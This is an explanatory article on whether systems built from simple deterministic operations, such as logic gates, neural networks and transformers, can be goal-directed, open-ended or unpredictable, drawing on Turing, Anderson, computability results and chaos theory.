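# Emergent complexity from simple components: whether systems built from fully specified operations can be open-ended and goal-directed

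## What is the disagreement about?

Emergent complexity is behaviour that appears in a system of many simple parts but wouldn't be mentioned in a description of any single part. Computers are an unusually clear example because engineers design the parts and can write down exactly what each one does. The disagreement is mostly about how much this knowledge of the parts tells us about the whole system.

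The disagreement now comes up mostly over artificial intelligence, and it usually starts when someone dismisses an AI system as "just" logic gates or "just" matrix multiplication. People draw two separate conclusions from this. The first is that a thing made of such operations cannot have goals or produce anything new. The second is that whoever knows the operations knows what the system will do. The biologist Michael Levin, as quoted in the essay *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other*, attributes the second to some of the people who write AI systems: "Well, I make them, I know what they do, it's just linear algebra."

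Neither conclusion implies the other. A machine might pursue goals even if its builders foresaw every step, and a machine without goals might still do things they did not foresee. Both conclusions have important consequences. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that if everyone came to believe that language models merely predict the next word, it would be hard to see why anyone should think them dangerous.

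### The terms

A *primitive* is a basic operation whose input determines its output. The usual example is a logic gate, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplication is another example, which engineers build from gates. *Composition* means connecting primitives so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others. With enough memory, a few types of gate can be composed to perform any computation.

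A system is *deterministic* if each combination of present state and input leads to exactly one next state. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, illustrate this with the instruction to add one to a variable x. If x was A before, it is A + 1 afterwards, and every other variable keeps its old value. Without that last condition, the instruction would not determine the memory's next state. A system is *predictable* if someone can know its outcome in advance, to a stated precision, with less work than running it. Ladkin and colleagues insist on distinguishing determinism from predictability.

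The word "analytic" has two senses, and the "just" argument depends only on the looser one. In that sense, a primitive is analytic if a person can write down its rule and study it completely on its own, as with gates and multiplications. In mathematics, a function f is analytic if near every point a it equals its power series, f(x) = c₀ + c₁(x − a) + c₂(x − a)² + …. The exponential function meets this stricter definition, but max(0, x), which many neural networks use, does not because its graph has a corner at zero, even though its rule takes one line to state. The strict definition doesn't apply to logic gates, since they accept only 0s and 1s.

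A *neural network* is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Multiplying and adding for a whole layer of units at once is a matrix multiplication, hence the slogan. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, put the number of weights in a large language model at between ten billion and a trillion.

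Language models work on *tokens*, chunks of text that are often not whole words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

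The same machine can be described accurately at different *levels of description*. A technician might list its voltages, a programmer its matrix multiplications, and a user might say that it is translating a letter. *High-level behaviour* is what the system does, described in terms of tasks, goals or answers. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people know a good deal about language models on every level. The gates follow simple rules, the software specifies the multiplications, and the engineers chose the training objective. Yet researchers keep failing to predict capabilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. They lack an account of the procedure that training has left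 in the weights.

Two further terms describe only behaviour, which an observer can check from outside. A system is *goal-directed* if it reaches the same end state by different routes when something obstructs or disturbs it. It is *open-ended* if it continues to produce new kinds of things without settling into repetition. A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever never repeats itself, but it isn't open-ended, because each new item is of the same kind as the last. Whether a system feels anything is a separate and harder question. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It allows attributing beliefs and desires to language models in some cases, on an undemanding reading of those words, but urges much more caution about conscious experience.

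### Four relations between parts and whole

When people say that a system is "just" its parts, they may mean that it contains nothing else, that the parts determine what it does, that the parts let us predict what it does, or that the parts explain what it does. A chess program is enough to show that these four claims are different.

A computer's logic gates, their wiring, the contents of its memory and the position on the board together determine a game-playing program's next move. The gates alone do not, because the same gates could also run a payroll program.

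Given all of that, and with no source of chance in the machine, the chess program can make only one move. But if it examines fifty million continuations first, even the person who wrote every line of it may be unable to predict the move in a difficult position without carrying out the same search. A strong player might guess correctly from knowledge of chess, but knowledge of the machine's gates would not help.

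It is also possible to predict what a system will do without being able to explain why. Many chess programs include a table that lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Anyone who can find the right entry in memory can predict the program's move without running it. The entry, say "king to e6", doesn't include the reason for the move, which might be that a king on e6 takes away the squares the opposing king needs to stop a pawn. That reason would apply equally to a program on different hardware or a person at a wooden board, but no list of gate states contains it in a form that carries over to those cases.

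The conclusion about foresight therefore needs the third relation, prediction. The premise "it is only gates" supplies the first and, with a good deal of added information, at most the second. The conclusion about capacity assumes that a whole cannot have a property that all its parts lack. Chess programs are a counterexample, since they play chess and none of their gates does. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls reasoning from parts to whole in this way a fallacy of composition and compares it to concluding that people can think only about chemistry because their brains run on chemicals such as norepinephrine. The counterexample refutes the general assumption, but showing that goals or continuing novelty in particular can come from parts without them takes separate evidence.

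### Lovelace, Turing and Anderson

Both conclusions are older than electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Ada Lovelace published a long set of notes on it in 1843. In a sentence that became famous, quoted here from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

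This is a claim about origination. Although Lovelace is the person most often cited for the view that machines only do what we tell them, she distinguished knowing the operations from knowing their results. In the same notes, she stresses that the Engine can solve a formula that nobody has worked out before, as long as the series of operations is known. She thought this might turn out to be the machine's greatest value, because some results take more labour than people can spare.

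In reply to the objection, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything, but had not proved that they couldn't. He added that the Engine was universal, so if any machine with discrete states could originate things, the Engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed. Another version of the objection says that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from well-known general principles.

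Turing then turned to what he considered a better version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurried way and took risks. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, then forget he had assumed it. This is limited evidence, because someone more careful might have predicted the machines easily, and an observer's surprise does not prove that a machine produced a new kind of thing. Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer's own mind. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a machine, a book or another person.

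Turing suggested that people believe machines cannot surprise us because they assume that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. This assumption is often useful, but it is false. Someone can know the rules of chess completely and have no idea whether White can force a win. Similarly, the parts of a system can determine behavior that we cannot predict from knowing those parts, even if we never make the kind of slip Turing described.

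Turing also noticed the attitude behind the word "just". He wrote that describing how a machine might do something admirable does not make much of an impression, because people think that the method, being mechanical, "is really rather base".

A generation later, the physicist Philip Anderson drew a similar distinction for matter in his 1972 paper "More Is Different". Critics of the "just" argument still use it, including Turner (2026) in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, an essay on the phrase "fancy autocomplete". Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the idea that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he rejected a second idea that people take to follow from it, the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who has the laws can reconstruct the world from them. Scale and complexity are the obstacles. For example, physicists had every fundamental law they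 needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, some thirty years before anyone explained it.

His simplest example was ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base to the other side, and this happens about thirty billion times a second. The molecule as a whole is therefore symmetric between the two sides, as are the laws of motion. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip less often, some so rarely that no one has observed it. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never turns itself inside out, and living things make sugar in only one of its two mirror-image forms. Chemists therefore have to set aside the symmetry of the laws when they describe sugar, although the same laws apply to ammonia and their symmetry is a good guide to that molecule.

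Anderson's argument is about what people can work out, and physicists did eventually explain superconductivity from laws they already had. The argument supports the view that being able to reduce a system to known laws does not guarantee that people can predict its behavior. It does not show that something in the whole escapes the laws of the parts, and Anderson did not think so. The argument applies to computers only by analogy, although the analogy is close.

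### "It isn't doing X, it's just doing Y"

*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the pattern of the modern argument, in which X is something impressive, like writing poetry or planning, and Y is something dull, like multiplying matrices or searching a tree. The post's reply is to repeat the pattern at lower and lower levels: the machine isn't really inferring causes, it's just learning that dogs have fur; it isn't learning that dogs have fur, it's just predicting pixels; it isn't predicting pixels, it's just multiplying matrices; and it isn't multiplying matrices, it's just changing voltages in transistors.

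According to the post, only the sentence about voltages is at all defensible, because it is the only one in which Y describes the physical device. A chip contains no matrices. Somebody has to read certain voltages as 0 and 1, and then read strings of those as numbers, though the same string could equally stand for a word or a date. Anyone who grants that the machine multiplies matrices has therefore already accepted a high-level description. They may still have grounds for rejecting "it recognises dogs", but they can't reject it merely for being high-level.

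Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make the same point by arguing that anyone who reduces a language model to a next-token predictor should explain why they don't reduce it further, to a "number cruncher". Their own answer is that a thing's function depends on what its makers optimised it for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and they think that is still its function, however many people use it to loosen hinges, because the company did not rework it for that. They consider language models to be like Play-Doh, because engineers first train them to predict tokens and then train them further to answer questions well. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise argues that people who call these systems "just autocomplete" confuse the first training objective with the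 finished system. Later training has changed the same weights, and other software can turn the model's output into actions.

Even when a model's task is exactly next-token prediction, that phrase reveals little about how the model does it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) cites work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by what amounts to rotating those curves.

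The LessWrong post goes further and proposes that if a machine for task X could be used for task Y with little extra work, and vice versa, it is meaningless to ask which task the machine is "really" doing. Commenters pointed out that exact matches are rare, and that when a match is only partial, the difference shows up in unusual cases. One cited Godot, a program for making video games, which uses shortcuts to imitate the look of light and so gives misleading results for a scene full of odd reflective materials. Another recalled that people once expected any machine that could play chess to need general strategic thinking, but chess programs turned out to play very well and do nothing else. Saying "It isn't thinking strategically, it's just running a chess algorithm" was therefore sensible, and a useful warning not to expect success outside chess.

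Only some sentences of this form are informative. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues propose a test with two conditions: the dull explanation must compete with the impressive one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and it must be the better of the two. "Just matrix multiplication" has trouble meeting either condition. Explaining a person's behaviour in terms of neurons does not obviously compete with explaining it in terms of reasons, and anyone who thinks machines are different needs to argue for that. Some biologists and philosophers do, holding that living agency is not computation at all. The matrix multiplication explanation is also uninformative, because it fits every possible output equally well and is always applied after the fact. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the Redescription Fallacy, and compare it to denying that a piano can produce harmony because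 it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

"Just looking up stored answers" describes a particular method, so it competes with the claim that the system works the answer out. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that used this method, with programmers having written in advance a good reply to anything a questioner could say. Most philosophers would deny that it was intelligent, however well it talked. Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as the default hypothesis about language models and seeing whether experiments refute it. Matrix multiplications could carry out either method, so pointing out that a model uses them doesn't show whether it looks answers up or works them out.

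### What the word "just" gets right

A computer gains no extra ingredient when its number of gates passes some threshold, and every output of a language model can be fully explained in arithmetic. Most opponents of the "just" argument accept this. *If Anyone Builds It* compares it to a photograph of flowers consisting of 1s and 0s, which may seem odd at first but is not mysterious after some study. Turner grants that the technical descriptions "aren't entirely wrong". The forum essay *Against LLM Reductionism* also finds some truth in them, but objects to the unargued corollaries attached to them, such as the idea that a model can only repeat what it has memorised. Weak emergence is enough to reject those corollaries. On that view, a whole can have properties that follow from its parts and their arrangement but can be derived only by step-by-step simulation. Rejecting the corollaries does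 not require strong emergence, the view that a whole can have properties that do not follow from its parts and their arrangement even in principle.

The dismissal is also a fair warning against reading too much into a system's output. One LessWrong commenter imagined a short program that prints a scream and a plea for mercy whenever someone presses a button. Those words would be strong evidence of pain if they came from a person, but anyone who has read the program knows why it prints them and that pain is not the cause.

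## How can simple fixed operations add up to any computation?

Engineers can build an entire computer from one type of gate, such as NAND. NAND, short for "not and", outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1.

| Input A | Input B | NAND(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Connecting the same signal to both inputs of a NAND gate makes a NOT gate, since NAND(1, 1) is 0 and NAND(0, 0) is 1. A NAND followed by a NOT is an AND, and a NAND with a NOT on each input is an OR. AND, OR and NOT can reproduce any truth table, however many inputs it has. Each row that should give 1 gets an AND that outputs 1 for that row only, with a NOT on every input that is 0 there. ORs then combine the outputs of the ANDs.

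### Adding with NAND gates

That recipe always works but often uses more gates than necessary. XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, needs only four NANDs:

- N₁ = NAND(A, B)
- N₂ = NAND(A, N₁)
- N₃ = NAND(B, N₁)
- XOR = NAND(N₂, N₃)

If A is 1 and B is 0, then N₁ is 1, N₂ is 0, N₃ is 1 and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then N₁ is 0, so N₂ and N₃ are both 1 and the output is 0.

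In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so adding two digits means writing down their XOR and carrying a 1 if both are 1. N₁ is already the NAND of the two digits, and a fifth gate, wired as a NOT, turns it into the carry. This five-gate circuit is a half adder. In every column after the first, there may also be a carry C coming in from the right. A full adder handles all three digits with nine gates. The first four compute the XOR of A and B as before (call the result N₄), and five more finish the job:

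- N₅ = NAND(N₄, C)
- N₆ = NAND(N₄, N₅)
- N₇ = NAND(C, N₅)
- sum = NAND(N₆, N₇)
- carry out = NAND(N₁, N₅)

A column produces a carry in two cases. Either A and B are both 1, which makes N₁ equal to 0, or exactly one of them is 1 and a carry has come in, which makes N₅ equal to 0. The last line outputs 1 in both cases because a NAND outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 0.

Four full adders in a row, 36 gates in all, can add 7 (0111) and 3 (0011):

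| Column | A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the fours column, for example, N₁ and N₄ are both 1. N₅ is therefore 0, which makes N₆ and N₇ both 1. The sum is then 0 and the carry is 1. Read from the eights column down to the ones, the sum digits are 1010, which is binary for ten. The NAND table contains no rule for adding numbers. The circuit adds because of how it is wired and how people read its outputs.

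### Memory and loops

Signals in the adder flow in one direction, so its output depends only on its present inputs. That changes if two NAND gates each feed their output back into the other. Let X = NAND(S, Y) and Y = NAND(R, X). While S and R are both 1, there are two stable possibilities: X is 1 and Y is 0, or X is 0 and Y is 1. Switching S briefly to 0 forces X to 1, and X stays at 1 after S returns. Switching R briefly to 0 has the opposite effect. The pair therefore stores one bit, and its output under the same inputs can differ according to what happened earlier. (Engineers avoid setting both inputs to 0 and releasing them at the same instant, because the pair could then settle either way.)

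A circuit without feedback does a fixed amount of work and stops. If it can store results, it can reuse the same gates on earlier results. The four full adders, with four memory cells and a clock that lets the cells change once per tick, can add up a list of any length as long as the total stays below 16. If the memory also holds instructions, and a stored value can determine which instruction comes next, the machine can repeat a step until some condition holds, so nobody has to fix the number of repetitions in advance.

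In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine of this kind, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time, and the machine has a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the right-hand end. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. This turns 11 (three) into 100 (four).

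Turing then showed that one fixed machine can simulate any other. Since the table of any machine M is finite, it can be written as a string of symbols on the tape of a universal machine, followed by M's input. The universal machine also records M's current state and head position. To carry out one step of M, it searches the string for the row that matches M's state and the symbol M is reading, then makes the change listed there. Its own table only has to cover searching, comparing and copying, so it can stay the same size however complicated M is. For the same reason, a computer can run a chess program or a payroll program without any change to its gates.

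A real computer falls short of this ideal because its memory is finite, and n bits of memory allow at most 2ⁿ states. Its other limits are time and the problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever halt. The simplicity of the gates adds no further limit, so building a machine from simple operations doesn't restrict it to simple tasks.

### Neurons, gliders and a row of cells

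Universal computation doesn't require electronics, or even parts designed for computing. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts studied networks of idealised neurons, each of which fires or stays silent at every tick of a clock. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs were active at the previous tick and none of its inhibitory inputs were. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of two gives AND and a threshold of one gives OR. A neuron with one constantly active input and an inhibitory connection from A gives NOT. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that such networks, given a tape and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Real neurons are far more complicated, so this was a result about idealised ones, but it carries over easily to artificial networks. For example, a unit that outputs 1 if 3 − 2A − 2B is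 positive and 0 otherwise is a NAND gate.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became public in 1970, has even less resemblance to a computer. It takes place on an unlimited square grid in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. All cells update at once:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
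- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The glider, a pattern of five live cells, returns to its original shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Another pattern, the glider gun, emits a new glider every thirty steps. A stream of gliders can carry a message if a glider in a given slot means 1 and a gap means 0.

Glider collisions can form logic gates, because two gliders that meet at right angles with suitable timing destroy each other. A gun's steady stream aimed across an input stream A makes a NOT gate. Each glider in A removes one from the gun's stream and each gap in A lets one through, so the gun's stream continues as NOT A. If this stream then crosses a second input B, B's gliders get through only where NOT A has a gap, which gives A AND B. Adding a NOT gate to that output makes a NAND gate. Other patterns turn and delay the streams so that they can serve as wires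 and memory. Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine in the Game of Life in 2000, and later a universal one.

Rule 110 is simpler still. It uses a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A cell holding 0 copies the neighbour on its right. A cell holding 1 becomes the NAND of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook's proof that the rule is universal, published in 2004, uses patterns that travel through a repeating background and interact when they meet. Cook arranged them to carry out a *cyclic tag system*, which has a working string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings that it cycles through. Each step deletes the first symbol of the working string and, if that symbol was 1, adds the current item on the list to the end. If the working string is 101 and the current item is 00, the next string is 0100. Cook showed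 that these systems can simulate any Turing machine. The proof needs an infinite row, with a particular repeating pattern set up on each side before the computation begins.

### How a language model produces a token

Language models are also compositions of fixed operations, and almost all of them use an architecture called the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts.

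The first part, *attention*, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the key at each position by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries in a key to get a score. The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each position's value by its share and adds up the results. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

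The second part is a small neural network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function such as max(0, x), and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Most models also include *normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard range.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, each pass through the model is deterministic. Chance enters only when the software draws a token, and fixing the random seed makes that draw repeatable.

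### Analytic functions, used once and used repeatedly

Many of these operations are analytic in the power-series sense. Matrix multiplication involves only sums and products. Softmax divides exponentials by their sum, which is never zero. GELU, a smooth alternative to max(0, x), multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Normalisation divides by a square root, and designers add a small positive number under the root to keep it away from zero. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominators are never zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses these facts to prove that a whole pass, up to the final vector, is analytic in the weights and the input vectors. The proof does not cover networks that use max(0, x), or the rounding that real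 hardware performs. Choosing a token is not analytic, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch the choice.

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random point has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the distance between the final vectors for two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. They conclude that with randomly initialised weights the two vectors almost surely differ, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. So a pass preserves more of its input than one might expect from a process with so much averaging.

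It would be a mistake to infer that analytic functions can only produce tame behaviour. Koiran and Moore (1999), in *Closed-form analytic maps in one and two dimensions*, proved that such functions can simulate a universal Turing machine if they are applied over and over, each output becoming the next input. The functions need only a finite number of trigonometric terms. At first it is hard to see how a smooth formula could carry out a program, which has to do different things in different cases. The following function shows how:

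f(x) = (x/2)·cos²(πx/2) + (3x + 1)·sin²(πx/2)

If x is an even whole number, the cosine term is 1 and the sine term is 0, so f halves x. If x is odd, the cosine term is 0 and the sine term is 1, so f gives 3x + 1. For example, f(6) is 3 and f(3) is 10. The formula gives different results for even and odd numbers without containing an "if".

Koiran and Moore used this kind of branching to imitate a *counter machine*, which stores a few whole numbers and can only add one, subtract one and test for zero. Even with so few operations, the idealised counter machine is universal. A single whole number can hold several counters, for instance as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ, where a, b and c are the counters. Doubling this number adds one to a, and a is zero exactly when the number is odd. They report that the simulation is exponentially slower than the original machine if the function acts on one variable, but keeps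 pace with it if the function acts on two or more.

Their construction also needs exact numbers, so a small disturbance can ruin it. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) removes both drawbacks, with functions of one variable that tolerate small errors and keep pace with the Turing machine. So neither smoothness nor modest noise rules out universal computation. But an analytic function must be applied repeatedly, because applying it once gives only one value, much as using the adder once gives one sum.

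### What transformers can compute

A language model also reuses its operations, because each token it produces becomes part of the next input. Researchers call the tokens it writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. Theoretical results about what transformers can compute depend heavily on how many of these tokens the model writes. They also depend on precision, the number of bits the model uses for each number in its calculations.

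Without intermediate tokens, a transformer has to finish within a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Theorists compare it to circuits with the same restriction, whose gates may have any number of inputs and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ allows majority gates too, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results:

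| Intermediate tokens | Precision | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | About log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About log n bits | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | About log n bits | Only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | About log n bits | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
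| No limit | Grows with length | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of n. But Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open, so the advantage of a long chain of thought over none is partly a conjecture.

To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. The transformer has no tape, so it uses these tokens to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the past movements to get the head's current position, then uses attention to find the most recent earlier step at which the head was there. The token for that step contains the symbol now in that position.

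These results depend on the assumptions in their proofs. Many proofs replace softmax with *hardmax*, in which a position draws only on the highest-scoring positions. The two rows of the table between TC⁰ and Turing machines assume a version of this. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. Softmax makes it difficult to pick out one past token but easy to count, so the paper simulates counter machines, as Koiran and Moore did. Its transformers need information about the distance between tokens to handle arbitrary text, and their attention scores have to grow with the length of the input.

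Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its context window, the stretch of text it can draw on, is long enough. The window works as a queue that holds the machine's tape, with the oldest token leaving as a new one arrives. Its length therefore has to match the memory the computation needs, which can be far smaller than the number of steps. A single transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine could run any program written into its prompt.

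*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Numbers that mark positions start to repeat, and small attention shares round to zero, so the model eventually cannot distinguish 1 + 1 + … + 1 from the same sum with more terms. This is compatible with Li and Wang's result because the two papers make different assumptions. Li and Wang use hardmax and adjust how the model marks positions whenever they lengthen the window, while Qiao and colleagues use softmax and leave everything fixed.

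Qiao and colleagues also prove that a transformer regains universality if it works in a loop with an external memory and a few simple tools for copying and replacing text. They tested this approach on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The model GLM4.5-air got 73% right when it had to answer in one response, and 83% when it did one operation at a time and stored each result. On short expressions the loop sometimes did worse, because it gave the model more chances to make a mistake. The experiment supports the claim that external memory helps in practice, but 30 operations are far too few to test a claim about unlimited length.

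For models at realistic sizes the restrictions are milder. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) fixes a maximum number of steps and lets the number and width of the layers grow with the logarithm of that maximum. Softmax and ordinary 16-bit rounding are then enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the model can periodically replace its chain of thought with a summary, its size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory required. Deployed models have limited contexts, so they are not universal in the strict sense, just as laptops are not because their memory is finite.

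Besides feeding back tokens, a model can reuse operations by sending its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) studies such models with blank tokens added as working space. If the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input, these models are as powerful as circuits whose depth grows at the same rate.

### What universality does not settle

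A proof of universality shows that some arrangement of the parts will carry out any given computation, but not that the arrangement will arise unless someone makes it. A universal Turing machine needs a program on its tape, and people carefully built the computers in the Game of Life. A random starting pattern in that game usually settles into scattered small shapes that stay still or blink.

The corresponding question for a neural network is whether training will find the right weights. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a model cannot always learn suitable weights even when they exist, and note that transformers are hard to train on some simple tasks that they can perform in principle. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that could summarise their working solved very hard puzzles reliably, whereas models of the same size without summaries failed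 once the text grew too long. Making the models larger helped, as the paper's theory suggested, but using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues prove that their transformers can learn from short examples and then handle longer ones, but the proof assumes an idealised learning procedure, not the training methods used in practice.

Knowing that simple operations can compute something doesn't tell us how many operations it takes. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different truth tables with n inputs, a number with more than 300 digits when n = 10. There are far too few small circuits to cover them all, and in 1949 Claude Shannon used this kind of counting to prove that most truth tables need a number of gates that grows exponentially with n. The programs people care about are rarely typical in this sense, but it can be very hard to tell how fast a particular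 problem can be solved. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting solves the problem but takes 2ⁿ attempts. For decades many theorists assumed that the time needed must grow as 2 to the power cn for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is at most proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time.

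Universality also does not show that everything in nature is computable. The proof shows only that a universal machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do. To conclude that a computer could reproduce any physical process, we must also assume that every such process follows rules a Turing machine can carry out to whatever precision matters. That assumption is a hypothesis about physics, and some biologists reject it for living organisms.

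## Why can a system of known, deterministic parts be unpredictable?

The rules of a closed deterministic system and its exact starting state determine everything it will do. Someone may still fail to predict its behavior, for three different reasons. They may not know the starting state precisely enough. There may be no procedure that answers their question for every system of that kind. Or the quickest way to get the answer may be to run the system. People often group these problems under words like "chaos" and "complexity", but some systems have only one of them.

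### Small errors that grow

One case of the *logistic map* repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, then about 0.0225. The rule involves no chance, and anyone with a pocket calculator can apply it.

Writing x as sin²θ shows how an error grows. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles θ and any error in it. The error in x is multiplied by a factor that depends on x, close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle, but over a long run it doubles on average at each step. The doubling stops only when the error is about as large as the range of possible values.

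An initial error of one part in ten billion therefore grows to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, after 33 steps. Since x always lies between 0 and 1, the forecast is worthless by then. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula. If errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), where t is the number of steps, a forecast stays within a tolerance δ for about

T = (1/λ) · log(δ/Cε)

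steps, where ε is the initial error and C is a constant. For the logistic map, λ is the natural logarithm of 2 and C is roughly 1. With the same initial error, a forecaster who needs x to within 0.01 gets about 27 steps. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds only ten.

Sensitivity rules out long, detailed forecasts from imprecise measurements, but it allows a shortcut for someone who knows the starting value precisely enough. The value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so a person with about 300 digits of θ could go straight to step 1,000. Sensitivity also allows statistical forecasts. For almost every starting value, about 20% of the results over a long run fall below 0.1.

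Digital computers can avoid this problem. Every bit in memory is exactly 0 or 1, and the circuits ignore small variations in voltage. Two identical computers running the same program on the same inputs will therefore produce the same outputs, including the same rounding errors, barring hardware faults. But replacing 4x(1 − x) with the algebraically equal 4x − 4x² changes the rounding. In ordinary arithmetic with about 16 significant digits, the two programs' outputs disagree completely after fifty-odd steps.

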